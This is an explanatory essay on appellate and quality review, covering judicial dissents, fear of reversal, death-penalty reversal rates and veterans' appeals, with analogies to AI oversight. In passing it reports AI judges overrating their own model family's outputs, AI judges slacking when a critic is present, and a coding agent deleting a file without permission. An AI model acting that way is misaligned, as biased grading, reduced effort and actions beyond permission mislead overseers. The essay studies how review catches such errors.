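A judge who dissents over minor matters lowers the average harm behind each dissent. The higher court then reviews fewer dissents, which emboldens the majority to issue worse rulings. In this example, the best threshold for dissenting is about 7.2. At that threshold, the threat of dissent keeps the majority from ever issuing a ruling that would provoke one.

Beim and colleagues show that a judge who shares the higher court's views exactly dissents too often to be the ideal dissenter. The judge decides whether to dissent after the majority has ruled. A dissent might get that ruling corrected, and the judge has no reason to consider how it weakens later threats.

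*Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2016) tested these ideas on en banc review, in which all the active judges of a circuit can vote to rehear a panel's decision. The data covered 5,589 panel decisions from 1986 to 2002, including all 792 that a full court reheard. Full courts normally rehear only about 1% of decisions.

The researchers looked at rulings that fitted the panel's leaning relative to the full court, such as a liberal ruling by a panel more liberal than its circuit. They expected a warning from the panel member whose views leaned most towards the full court's side. Because a dissent is more convincing from someone who usually agrees with the majority, it mattered how close that judge's views were to the majority's. When the judge dissented, the case had a 17% chance of a rehearing if their views were close, but only a 3% chance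 if they were far apart.

Dissents also mattered much more when the panel itself was far from the full court:

| Panel's views | Chance of rehearing without a dissent | With a dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the full court's | 5% | 51% |
| Close to the full court's | 0.3% | 4% |

The 51% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 71%. But when a panel ruled against its own leaning, the dissenter's closeness to the majority made no difference, as the theory predicts. The theory was less accurate about outcomes, because it implies that the full court will always reverse after a warning of this kind, but full courts sometimes upheld the panel. They reversed 68% of all the decisions they reheard.

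### Does the threat of review make judges more careful?

The search example suggests that review can improve even decisions that nobody reviews. Shavell (2006) makes a similar argument about appeals of right in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*. Suppose the correct award in a lawsuit is $100,000, an appeal costs $10,000, and the judge would like to award $150,000. The defendant will appeal any award above $110,000, so the judge awards exactly that. The threat of appeal removes most of the error, though no appeal takes place. Random monitoring, which the US veterans' benefits system uses alongside appeals, can also deter bad decisions, but only if someone does the checks.

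In this model the error can be no larger than the cost of an appeal, so appeals should be as cheap as possible. But in Shavell's earlier model, appeals had to be expensive enough to deter people who had rightly lost. A designer might therefore charge a fee for appeals when expecting honest mistakes, but subsidize them when expecting biased judges. The threat of appeal is weaker if the higher court can refuse to hear the case. If only the claimant can appeal, as with decisions about Social Security benefits, the threat does not stop officials from being too generous.

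The opposing argument is that judges who expect someone to correct their mistakes will take less care. Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, compare appeals to a phone's auto-correct, which may make people type less carefully. Chopard, Fain and Roussey (2018), in *Does the Appeals Process Reduce the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, likewise find that an appeals process reduces a judge's effort under some conditions.

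In Feess and Sarel's model, the effect depends on how the trial judge's work affects the appeals court's accuracy. Suppose careful work raises a judge's accuracy from 80% to 90%. Without appeals, it prevents 10 errors per 100 cases. Now suppose that losers appeal every case and the appeals court is right 95% of the time, whatever the trial judge does. Careful work then prevents no errors, since 5 per 100 cases remain either way. It still reduces reversals from 23 to 14 per 100 cases, so a judge who fears reversal has a reason to be careful, but one who cares only about the final outcome does not.

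The result is different if the appeals court relies on the trial judge's record. If careful work by the trial judge raises the appeals court's accuracy from 85% to 97%, it prevents 12 errors per 100 cases, more than it would without appeals. Feess and Sarel (2018) therefore expect appeals to encourage more effort in common-law systems, where appeals courts work from the trial record, than in civil-law systems, such as those of continental Europe, where they reconsider the whole case. In the laboratory experiment in *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System*, participants made more effort when the reputational loss from a reversal was larger and when their effort also made the appeals court more accurate.

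AI judges may slack too, as some did in Elasky and colleagues' debate experiment when a critic was present.

### Do judges actually fear reversal?

The evidence from real courts is mixed on whether fear of reversal influences judges. Lower courts widely comply with the Supreme Court, but this could come from respect for its authority as well as from fear of reversal. Feess and Sarel's survey of earlier research cites studies in which judges tried to avoid reversal to protect their preferred policies or reduce their workload. It also cites work suggesting that reversal harms appeals judges' reputations too little to change what they do, and that judges find it hard to predict which decisions a higher court will review.

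Berlemann and Christmann (2016), in *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?*, provide more direct evidence from the case records of a German trial court. Easily observed features of a case predicted the chance of an appeal. Judges tended to put in less effort when that chance was low, even after the researchers accounted for the complexity of the case. This suggests that the threat of appeal encourages effort, but it also means that people who seem unlikely to appeal may get less careful decisions. If insurers' staff behave the same way, that would add to the disadvantage of patients who rarely contest insurance denials.

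There is also evidence that panels react to threats of dissent or reversal that are never carried out. Beim and Kastellec, in *The Interplay of Ideological Diversity, Dissents, and Discretionary Review*, found that the possibility of a dissent played a significant part in how panels ruled in death-penalty appeals, so counting only actual dissents understates the influence of dissent.

### Escaping review by shading the facts

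Appeals courts mostly defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, so a judge who dislikes a rule can apply it exactly as written and change the findings instead. Kastellec describes a model of this by Gennaioli and Shleifer (2008), who call it "judicial fact discretion" and show that it can seriously damage the appeals process.

Suppose the rules call for a much longer sentence when a defendant sold more than 500 grams of a drug. A judge who thinks this too harsh could refuse to apply the rule and risk a reversal. The judge could more safely find, on conflicting evidence, that the defendant sold 450 grams. The sentence is then correct on the stated facts, and an appeals court would have to re-examine the evidence to see anything wrong. Kastellec notes that there are many anecdotes about judges doing this but few systematic studies. One such study, by Schanzenbach and Tiller in 2007, found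 evidence suggesting that federal trial judges slant their findings of fact in sentencing.

As noted earlier, deference keeps a reviewer from overturning correct decisions. But a judge with a leaning can hide it in findings of fact that the reviewer doesn't check, so whether to defer depends on how common deliberate defiance is. A higher court could defer on most facts but sometimes check those that put a case just on the side of the line the judge is known to favour.

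Cameron and colleagues had the same problem in their data. They left the lower court's finding on probable cause out of their measure of how intrusive a search was, because that is where a judge can bend the facts. Segal had earlier detected no effect from these findings on the Supreme Court's final ruling once it took a case. The justices apparently formed their own view of the evidence. For similar reasons, some designers of approval systems for coding agents hide the agent's explanations from its reviewer.

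### AI judges that favour their own models

AI models that judge other models' output can have leanings too. The best studied is self-preference, a tendency to overrate their own answers. Some judges also favour other models in their family, which usually come from the same developer.

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate bias from sound judgment, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores with trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares each judge with a panel of outside judges. On medical questions, every AI judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. The bias appeared whether or not the judges could see which model had written each answer.

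Other studies show that the leaning varies widely. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges picked their own family's output 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than other judges did, but a Qwen judge picked its family's 2.8 points less often. *UDA* (2025) reports leanings from −38% to +90% across judges on one set of questions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every judge tested on tasks with images favoured its own answers.

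Several studies found little or no sign that models favor their own answers or those of related models. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found at most a small self-preference when models graded factual answers, perhaps because facts leave less room for taste. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong family pattern among leading models judging child-safety risks. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the family effects for three generators were all within 0.04 standard deviations of zero once the analysis removed differences in quality.

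A trigger modelled on the Supreme Court's would let a decision stand when a judge rejected output from its own model family, and would sometimes send the decision to a person when the judge approved such output. Measurements on the task in question have to determine which decisions are suspicious, because for the Qwen judge of story feedback they would be the rejections. Checking only for a shared family may also miss some bias, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that merely behaved like them.

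A bigger problem is that the lower court in Cameron and colleagues' model knows all the facts and makes no honest mistakes, whereas AI judges make many. Suppose an AI judge assesses 100 outputs from its own family, 80 good and 20 bad.

| Judge's leaning | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Rejections | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 4 (5%) | 24 | 8 (33%) |
| Slight | 80 | 6 (8%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
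| Strong | 95 | 15 (16%) | 5 | 0 |

The slight leaning adds 4 approvals per 100, about the same as the effect for Gemma. The trigger would then send approvals to a person, though only 8% of them are wrong, and leave rejections unchecked, though 30% of them are wrong. It selects the right decisions only when the leaning is strong enough to outweigh ordinary mistakes, as in the last row. Many of the measured leanings look too small for that, so a designer should first compare the error rates of approvals and rejections on a sample that people have checked.

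The courts' method of reviewing only a fraction of suspicious decisions may not suit AI judges either. It works because lower judges fear reversal and adjust their rulings, and none of these studies tested whether a model's self-preference shrinks when review becomes more likely. If it doesn't, review helps only by correcting errors, and those corrections have to justify the effort. The designer would then do better to pick a judge that is less biased on that task, or to average the scores of judges from several model families.

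## Death-penalty appeals and the errors each tier of courts found

Selection effects make most reversal rates hard to interpret, but they distort the rates for US death sentences much less than those for insurance denials or Supreme Court cases. Nearly every state that has the death penalty requires an appeal of every death sentence, and prisoners facing execution have good reason to pursue later rounds of review. Review is still one-sided, since prosecutors generally can't appeal when a jury chooses prison instead of death.

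### Three rounds of review

A death sentence can go through three rounds of review. On direct appeal, the state's highest criminal court reviews the trial record. In state post-conviction review, state judges consider problems that the record doesn't show, such as a defence lawyer who never investigated the case. In federal habeas corpus review, federal judges decide whether the state violated the US Constitution. If a court overturns the conviction or sentence in any round, it usually sends the case back for a new trial or sentencing hearing, and later rounds don't review the old sentence.

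In *A Broken System* (2000), Liebman, Fagan and West traced 5,760 death sentences that 34 states imposed from 1973 to 1995. No central record existed, so they spent nine years compiling the results from published rulings, a census of death row and conversations with lawyers. The table covers the 28 states where at least one case had completed all three rounds of review.

| Round | Sentences reviewed | Overturned | Share overturned | Per 100 original sentences |
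|---|---|---|---|---|
| State direct appeal | 4,364 | 1,782 | 41% | 41 |
| State post-conviction | At most 2,582 | At least 248 | At least 10% | 6 |
| Federal habeas corpus | 599 | 237 | 40% | 21 |

Of every 100 sentences, the first round overturns 41 and leaves 59. The second overturns 10% of those, or 6, and leaves 53. The third overturns 40% of those, or 21. The combined rate is

0.41 + (0.59 × 0.10) + (0.53 × 0.40) = 0.68

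so only 32 of the 100 sentences survive. The 10% is a lower limit, because Liebman and colleagues didn't know how many post-conviction cases the courts had decided and divided by all the cases that were eligible. This hardly matters for the total. If 30% of those cases were still undecided, the combined rate would rise only to about 70%.

Counting only finished cases would have overstated the reversal rate. Gelman, Liebman and colleagues (2003), in *A broken system*, used a slightly updated version of the data. By 1995, courts had reversed 40% of all the death sentences and upheld 6% in all three rounds, while 54% were still under review. Courts had therefore reversed 87% of the finished cases. But one reversal finishes a case, while a sentence has to pass three rounds, often over nine years or more, to count as upheld. A company that counted only its closed reviews would also overstate its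 reversal rate if its reviewers closed reversals faster than confirmations.

Multiplying the rates avoids this problem but assumes that the 599 cases that had finished federal review were similar to those still awaiting it. The finished cases were probably older on average, from when states were still getting used to new death-penalty laws. However, the federal reversal rate stayed between 30% and 45% in most years from 1983 on, so the distortion is probably modest.

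### What counted as a serious error

Liebman and colleagues counted an error as serious only if a court overturned the conviction or death sentence because of it. The defence generally had to discover the error and object in time, and the error had to be harmful or of a kind that nearly always is. In the second round, the most common reasons for reversal were incompetent defence lawyers (37%) and misconduct by police or prosecutors, mostly hiding evidence (19%). Gelman and colleagues found that illegal searches, a standard example of a "technicality", accounted for one case in a sample of about 830 direct-appeal reversals.

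The definition leaves out errors that courts noticed but excused as harmless. The Illinois Supreme Court excused errors in Anthony Porter's trial because it considered the evidence of guilt "overwhelming". Porter later went free after another man confessed.

### A last round that overturned 40%

Gelman and colleagues point out that a final inspection should normally find very few defects. Of every 100 death sentences, the state courts overturned 47 and the federal courts another 21. If all 68 reversals were justified, the state courts caught 69% of the errors, or less if the federal courts missed some too.

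In an article for the general public, Liebman, Fagan and West asked what a fourth check would find, which depends on how many errors the federal judges missed. If those judges caught 80% of the errors that reached them, about 5 of the 32 surviving sentences were still flawed, compared with 21 if they caught only half.

But these estimates assume that all the courts were looking for the same errors in the same material, which they were not. By the time a case reached federal court, the defence might have found new evidence, or the Supreme Court might have announced a rule that applied to old cases. A state court could therefore have ruled correctly on the evidence and law it had and still been overturned. Federal judges, who hold office for life, may also have been more willing to overturn death sentences than state judges, most of whom had to win elections.

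On paper, the federal standard was the narrowest of the three. Federal judges could not act on violations of state law alone and generally could not overturn a conviction because of an illegal search. These limits make the 40% figure more surprising. A 1996 law has since made federal judges defer much more to state courts, so the figure describes an earlier system.

How often a court reverses death sentences can depend heavily on who its judges are. California's supreme court reversed 55 of the 66 death sentences it reviewed (83%) between 1979 and 1986, when Rose Bird was chief justice. Voters then removed Bird, and under the next chief justice the court reversed only 31 of 205 (15%) between 1987 and 1995. Trials are very unlikely to have improved enough in so short a time to explain the drop.

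Reversal rates also depend on the cases that reach the reviewer. The same federal appeals court reviewed death sentences from three states, and the reversal rates were 37% for Florida, 45% for Alabama and 65% for Georgia. Since the reviewers were the same, the differences probably came from the trials or from how well each state's courts had already caught errors.

### Wrong sentence or wrong conviction?

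Latzer and Cauthen (2000), in *Capital Appeals Revisited*, objected that the 68% lumps together two kinds of error. By their count, courts set aside only about 27% of capital convictions, and most of those defendants were later convicted again. In the other reversals, courts overturned only the death sentence. They concluded that trial courts determine guilt acceptably well and, in line with the agency view of courts, that the real conflict is between trial judges and jurors who support death sentences and appeals courts that are less supportive of them.

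Liebman, Fagan and West (2000), in *Death Matters*, replied that the 27% came from a sample of 1990s cases and isn't comparable with their figure. The search terms, such as "death sentence", also tended to miss cases in which a court threw out the whole conviction. A quick check found 40 missing reversals, 83% of them of convictions. The categories were also inconsistent. Some states decide whether a murder was serious enough for the death penalty at the guilt stage and others at the sentencing stage, so the same mistake could count as a conviction error in California and a sentencing error in Texas.

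In the later data, 59% of a sample of direct-appeal reversals overturned a finding that the defendant was guilty of murder or that the murder was of the kind that can carry a death sentence. About half of the reversals in the later rounds did too. This implies that roughly 38 of every 100 death sentences were reversed on one of those grounds, which is more than Latzer and Cauthen's 27% but far below the 68% reversed for any reason.

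Liebman and colleagues also argued that sentencing errors are serious in their own right because they can end a life. *Death is the Whole Ball Game*, a second reply, adds that once a court overturns a death sentence, the death-penalty system has failed at its main task. This seems right for judging whether the system selects the right people for execution, but Latzer and Cauthen's measure is better for judging whether it convicts the right people. A company whose AI system bans users should likewise track two error rates, one for whether the user broke a rule and one for whether a ban was the right penalty.

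Retrials give some idea of how much the errors mattered. Liebman and colleagues knew the eventual outcome in 301 cases that courts had reversed in the second round:

| Outcome after reversal | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New death sentence | 54 | 18% |
| Lesser sentence | 225 | 75% |
| Not guilty of the capital crime | 22 | 7% |

The result changed in 82% of cases, which suggests that the errors were not trivial. But a different result doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. After ten years, witnesses may have died, and a prosecutor may prefer a plea bargain to another expensive trial. Two juries can also disagree about the same evidence.

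To separate these effects, someone would have to retry a sample of the cases in which courts had upheld the death sentence. If half of those also ended in a lesser sentence, the 82% would be much less damning. No state would do this, but a company could easily have a sample of its upheld AI decisions decided again.

### How many were innocent

Of the people sentenced to death in the US from 1973 to 2004, 1.6% had been exonerated, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *National Academy of Sciences Study Shows High Rate of Innocence* (2014). This understates how many were innocent, because many prisoners leave death row for an ordinary prison sentence. Their chance of exoneration then drops sharply, probably because lawyers and courts pay less attention to them.

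*Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) corrects for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. For example, suppose 1,000 people receive death sentences. In the first ten years, 10 of them (1%) are exonerated and then another 590 have their sentences reduced, which leaves 400 on death row. In the next ten years, 8 of those 400 (2%) are exonerated. The raw rate is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%. But if everyone had stayed on death row and faced the same odds, the rate would have been 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%.

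Gross and colleagues applied this method to 7,482 death sentences and 107 exonerations of people who were still under threat of execution, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Death Row Study* (2014). They estimated that at least 4.1% of the defendants would have been exonerated if all of them had stayed under sentence of death indefinitely. They consider this a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent. It would be too low if prisoners who left death row were more likely to be innocent than those who stayed. It also leaves out innocent people who would not have been cleared however much attention their cases received.

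The gap between 68% and 4.1% shows how different a procedural error is from a wrong outcome. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but even if courts had overturned every innocent defendant's sentence, most reversals would still have involved guilty people. Guilty people can be convicted at unfair trials, and an honest witness who identifies the wrong man can lead a fair trial to convict someone innocent.

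AI systems can make both kinds of error. A coding agent breaks procedure if it deletes a file without permission, even if it was the right file to delete. Another agent may follow every rule but misread an invoice and pay the wrong amount. Reviewers can often find the procedural error in the agent's log, but they may have to check the invoice to find the misreading.

The drop in exonerations also suggests that a partial correction can hide an error. An innocent prisoner whose death sentence becomes a life sentence is safer but less likely to go free. Similarly, if a reviewer cuts a wrongful permanent ban to one month, the user may stop appealing, and the company may never learn that the user broke no rules.

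### Estimating judges' errors from their votes

Another way to estimate error rates uses only judges' votes. *The Value of Information in the Court* (Iaryczower and Shum, 2012) applied it to US Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 2008 in which all nine justices voted. Iaryczower and Shum assumed that each case has a right answer that nobody can observe, and that each justice receives a private, imperfect signal of it, with errors that are independent between justices. They also allowed justices to differ in how much evidence they need before voting for a particular side.

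Under these assumptions, the pattern of votes shows how accurate and biased each justice is. Accurate and unbiased justices would usually vote together. A justice who almost always votes for the same side is probably biased, and one who sides with the minority in unpredictable ways probably has poor information. This method could misjudge a justice who is often alone but right. Iaryczower and Shum tried to reduce this problem by adjusting for features of each case and justice.

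In one group of economic cases from 1994 to 2004, Justice Breyer voted for the party that brought the case an estimated 93% of the time when the law favoured that party and 14% when it didn't. The law favoured that party in an estimated 61% of these cases, which implies that Breyer was wrong in about 9% of them. The same calculation gives about 17% for Justice Stevens.

The estimates for the court as a whole are much lower. In a group of cases about basic rights, its estimated error rate was below 2% in later years, though it was above 10% for some line-ups of justices in the 1950s and 1960s. The low figures depend heavily on the justices' errors being independent. If nine judges are each wrong 17% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 17% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

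The method can't detect a mistake that all nine justices share, because it would treat their unanimous answer as evidence of what the law says. Iaryczower and Shum did find evidence that the justices don't simply pool their information. If they did and differed only in bias, the same justice in any pair would favour the party bringing the case every time the two disagreed. In 41 similar cases, nearly every pair switched sides at least once. This suggests that the justices form separate opinions, but they may still make the same mistakes. Hansen and colleagues (2015) reproduced Iaryczower and Shum's results but questioned how robust they are.

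Many legal scholars would also question whether every Supreme Court case has a right answer. The method may suit AI reviewers better, since many of their questions, such as whether a parcel arrived, clearly have one. A company could use the method to estimate each reviewer's error rate without knowing the true answers, but mistakes that reviewers share would cause the same trouble.

### Three reviewers who each catch half

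Independence matters just as much when reviewers work one after another. Suppose each of three tiers would catch half of all errors on its own. If their misses are independent, half of the errors get past the first tier, a quarter past the second and an eighth past the third. If all three miss the same errors, the second and third tiers catch nothing new, and half of the errors remain.

The table shows these two extremes and a case in between. Each row starts with 1,000 errors, of which any tier working alone would catch 500.

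| Errors that no tier can see | Caught by first tier | Caught by second | Caught by third | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 250 | 500 | 167 | 56 | 278 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

For errors of procedure, the death-penalty data look more like the first row than the last. The federal courts still overturned 40% of the sentences that reached them, so they can't have had the same blind spots as the state courts. They probably differed partly because the later rounds considered evidence from outside the trial record. Different standards of review also contributed, so some federal reversals may not have corrected errors that the state courts missed.

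The evidence on how well appeals catch wrongful convictions of innocent people is thinner and less reassuring. Liebman and colleagues list five men, including Porter, who turned out to be innocent or probably innocent after their death sentences had passed every round of review. Appeals judges mostly accept the trial court's findings of fact, so a mistaken eyewitness can mislead every tier. Here the courts may be closer to the last row, though five cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

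Court data can't show how often the tiers miss the same errors, because federal judges never review the sentences that state courts have already overturned. A company can estimate this for its own reviewers by giving two of them the same random sample of decisions. Suppose the first finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second reviewer caught half of the first one's errors, so if their misses are independent, the second caught about half of all errors and the sample contains about 100. Together they found 80, which leaves about 20 that both missed. If the two tend to overlook the same errors, the number that both missed is higher.

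## Random checks and appeals in US veterans' benefits cases

The US veterans' benefits system applies both appeals and random checks to the same decisions, so researchers can use each to test the other.

A veteran who wants payment for an injury or illness from military service applies to the claims office of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). A veteran who disagrees with the result can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, a VA tribunal that decides about 100,000 cases a year. The next appeal is to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the VA. According to *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026), veterans appeal 8% to 9% of Board decisions to the court each year. Hennings is a former Board judge who now works for a law firm that represents veterans. Review by the court is one-sided because the VA can't appeal when it thinks the Board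 was too generous.

The Board also has attorneys in its quality office check a random sample of its judges' draft decisions for errors. When they find one, they send the judge a memo, and the judge can correct the draft before the veteran receives it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sends back.

### An experiment with nearly 600,000 cases

*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used the random draw to test whether the checks worked. The researchers had internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the quality office reviewed 5% to 10% of drafts. Because the draw was random, reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way. If the memos had fixed errors that mattered, veterans would have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court would have remanded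 fewer of them. The researchers found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands, and they describe their estimates as precise.

A rough calculation suggests that the researchers would have noticed if the checks had prevented one appeal in ten. Suppose the attorneys reviewed 30,000 of 600,000 drafts and veterans appealed 8% of all decisions. Chance alone would then move the reviewed group's appeal rate by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. Preventing one appeal in ten would have lowered the rate by 0.8 points.

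But the programme could hardly have prevented that many. For more than a decade the Board reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were free of errors, so the attorneys sent memos about fewer than one draft in ten. Suppose the attorneys faulted 6% of drafts, the judges fixed every one, and no veteran appealed a corrected decision. If those drafts would otherwise have been appealed at the usual rate of 8%, the overall appeal rate would have fallen only to about 7.5%.

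A simple comparison of the two groups also can't detect deterrence. When judges sign a draft, they don't know whether the quality office will select it. If the chance of a check made them more careful, they would be more careful with every draft, and both groups would improve equally.

### Why the court sent back decisions that had passed

When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court still remanded nearly three-fourths of them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

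A selection effect could be part of the explanation. If veterans appealed 80 of 1,000 decisions and the court remanded 60 of those, the Board could still have been right 94% of the time.

This doesn't justify the Board's figure, however, because the attorneys should then have found those 60 flawed decisions, and the court would have had little reason to remand the ones they passed. If they faulted 60 of 1,000 drafts and passed 940, then at the same rates veterans would appeal about 75 of the 940, and the court would remand about 56. The table shows the resulting accuracy by the court's standard, if we count every remand as a flaw and assume that the 60 faulted drafts were flawed too.

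| Per 1,000 drafts | If all unappealed decisions were sound | If unappealed decisions were flawed as often as appealed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts that the attorneys passed | 56 | 705 |
| All flawed drafts | 116 | 765 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 24% |

Even on the assumption most generous to the Board, its accuracy by the court's standard was below the published range. The table's range is wide because nobody in this example has applied the court's standard to the unappealed decisions.

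The experiment helps to separate the effect of veterans choosing which decisions to appeal from the effect of a lenient standard in the quality office. Veterans make that choice whether or not the office has checked a decision, so it should raise the remand rate about equally for checked and unchecked decisions. If the office's attorneys had been looking for the same flaws as the court, the checked decisions would still have done better on appeal. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, reports that the checked decisions did no better than the rest.

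*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) cites a second piece of evidence, the study's finding that errors were about as common among unappealed decisions as among all decisions. If veterans had appealed nearly every flawed decision, the unappealed ones would have had a much lower error rate. But this comparison can miss a moderate tendency to appeal flawed decisions, because unappealed decisions make up most of the total. If 6% of unappealed decisions and 12% of appealed ones contained errors, the overall rate would still be only about 6.5%.

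### What the attorneys counted as an error

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the quality office. Its report, *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), explains that the office's attorneys look only for errors the Board calls "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. Most of the attorneys, as well as their chief, must agree that a problem is an undebatable error before they can send the judge a memo.

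The court is stricter and often remands a case because the Board explained its findings inadequately. Such failures account for about three-quarters of the reasons for remand that the Board recorded. Lawyers can easily disagree about whether an explanation is adequate, so a rule that counts only undebatable errors is likely to miss many of these cases.

In 2002, GAO had found the opposite problem. The Board's published accuracy rate was too low because it counted flaws, such as formatting errors, that would never lead the court to reverse or remand a decision. The Board later changed its method. An accuracy rate can be too high or too low if the checkers and the higher tier disagree about what counts as an error.

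An agency's standard for quality review can also weaken without any formal change. Ho and colleagues mention one such case in their 2021 report, and they recommend publishing the exact criteria along with the score and having reviewers check one another's work.

### Does a remand mean the decision was wrong?

The Board objects to using remands to measure its quality. In its reply to GAO, it pointed out that most remands come from agreements between the veteran's representative and the department's lawyers, which a court clerk approves without a judge ruling on the case. It also noted that the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals.

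*Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review* (Ridgway and Ames, 2018) found that remands over inadequate explanations make up the overwhelming majority of the court's output. By Hennings's account of the paper, the Board often reaches the same result again with better-written reasons. The remand rate therefore overstates how often the Board wrongly denied benefits.

The tiny number of reversals understates the errors in the department's decisions, though. The court can reverse a finding only if it is clearly erroneous, and it can send a doubtful case back without deciding who should win. Court officials told GAO that when the department agrees to a remand, it generally acknowledges a factual or legal error or a need for more information. It is hard to see how the department's lawyers could concede so many errors in decisions its quality office had passed.

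As with the death-penalty reversals, we would need to know what happened after each remand to tell procedural errors from wrong outcomes. Either way, a remand for a poor explanation gives the Board more work and makes a veteran wait longer. Cases that the court had sent back made up almost 14% of the Board's workload in fiscal 2022.

### An agency that scores itself

The Board reported its accuracy rate to Congress and the public, and according to Daniel Ho, its performance measures also affected its funding. This created a conflict of interest, because each memo gave a judge the chance to correct the decision in a veteran's case but also lowered the Board's score, even if the judge fixed the mistake in time. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design", since finding errors worked against the accuracy target.

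Gailmard, Ho and Krass go further in *Congressional Intervention in Agency Adjudication* (2025), saying the programme was manipulated to manufacture high accuracy rates. Ho worked on both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first. But the department's own general counsel also questioned the accuracy rates in 2010, and about 100 of the Board's attorneys told congressional committees in 2017 that they had lost confidence in its management. David Ames, one of the researchers on the earlier study, had been chief of the quality office and came to suspect that its work did not help veterans.

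The score also stayed high when the Board began deciding far more cases. According to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, the Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, a 62% increase, and reported 94% accuracy for 2018. Judges might have worked faster without making more mistakes, but a score based on such a lenient standard can't show whether they did.

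This kind of conflict can distort a score even if no one means to deceive. An attorney who is unsure whether a flaw is "undebatable" knows that writing a memo will annoy a judge and hurt the office's numbers, while staying silent will cause no trouble at work. If several attorneys usually stay silent when unsure, the score will rise even if the decisions don't improve.

Agencies can also have a reason to find too many errors of one kind. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration began a review programme that at first targeted judges who granted disability benefits unusually often. This could catch overpayments but would miss wrongful denials by stricter judges, and it pressured judges to refuse more claims. Lawsuits and political opposition eventually ended the programme. Drawing cases at random from all judges makes this bias harder to introduce, though reviewers can still be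 stricter about one outcome than the other.

### GAO's findings in 2023

By 2023 the Board had cases under two procedures, an older one and one from a 2017 reform. In fiscal 2022, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer procedure, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Curda estimates that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions under this procedure contained errors by the Board's own definition, before any corrections.

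The sample was large enough, but the Board handled the results carelessly. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined. When staff rebuilt those data from old memos and emails, the results didn't match the rates the Board had given GAO. For fiscal 2020, the Board supplied one file with 208 errors and another with 199, and nobody could explain the difference.

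Judges were also free to ignore the memos, and the Board did not track whether they corrected their drafts. Even after an attorney found an undebatable error, persuaded the rest of the team and wrote to the judge, the veteran might receive the faulty decision.

The Board had done little to learn from its errors. The court was remanding about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, but the Board had not studied why. Mistakes about which issues the Board had the power to decide fell from about 20% of the errors found in fiscal 2021 to 4% in fiscal 2022. Officials didn't know the reason, which makes it hard to tell whether anything the Board did had helped, or to repeat it.

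GAO also criticised the Board for not checking whether different judges decide similar cases consistently. The Board replied that judges must be independent and that facts differ from case to case. GAO accepted that some variation is normal but argued that large gaps could reveal a misunderstanding of the law. In one SSA office, for example, one judge granted 89% of claims and another granted 19%, though both heard claims from the same population. The SSA has used "heat maps" of errors to see whether a mistake is common among its judges or limited to one.

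### Changes since 2023

The Board has since fixed some of the record-keeping. According to updates to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Board adopted a written procedure in December 2024 that requires a second official, from its budget office, to certify the calculation. It also renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate", a more modest description of what it measures.

Judges now have ten days to say whether they will correct an error, and the Board calculates a "compliance rate" from their answers. Officials said in 2025 that this rate was high, but it includes judges who say they will make a correction, so it doesn't show how many decisions changed. The Board also sends judges monthly reports on their remanded decisions and has said that it now returns those cases to the judge who signed them.

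In 2025 GAO still listed two of its four recommendations as open. The Board had hired a consultant to help study the causes of errors and remands but had not yet produced the plan GAO wanted. It also continued to reject a study of consistency. GAO first recommended that study in 2002, according to its *VA Disability Benefits* (2005). A bill tracked in Congress Docket's *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025* (2025) would make the Board identify the causes of remands in its annual report. A House committee advanced the bill in May 2026.

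The table compares recent results from four kinds of review, using figures that Hennings compiled.

| Review | Trigger | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior official in the claims office | Veteran's request | Fiscal 2025 | Granted 24% |
| Board of Veterans' Appeals | Appeal | Fiscal 2025 | Granted or remanded 66%, at least in part |
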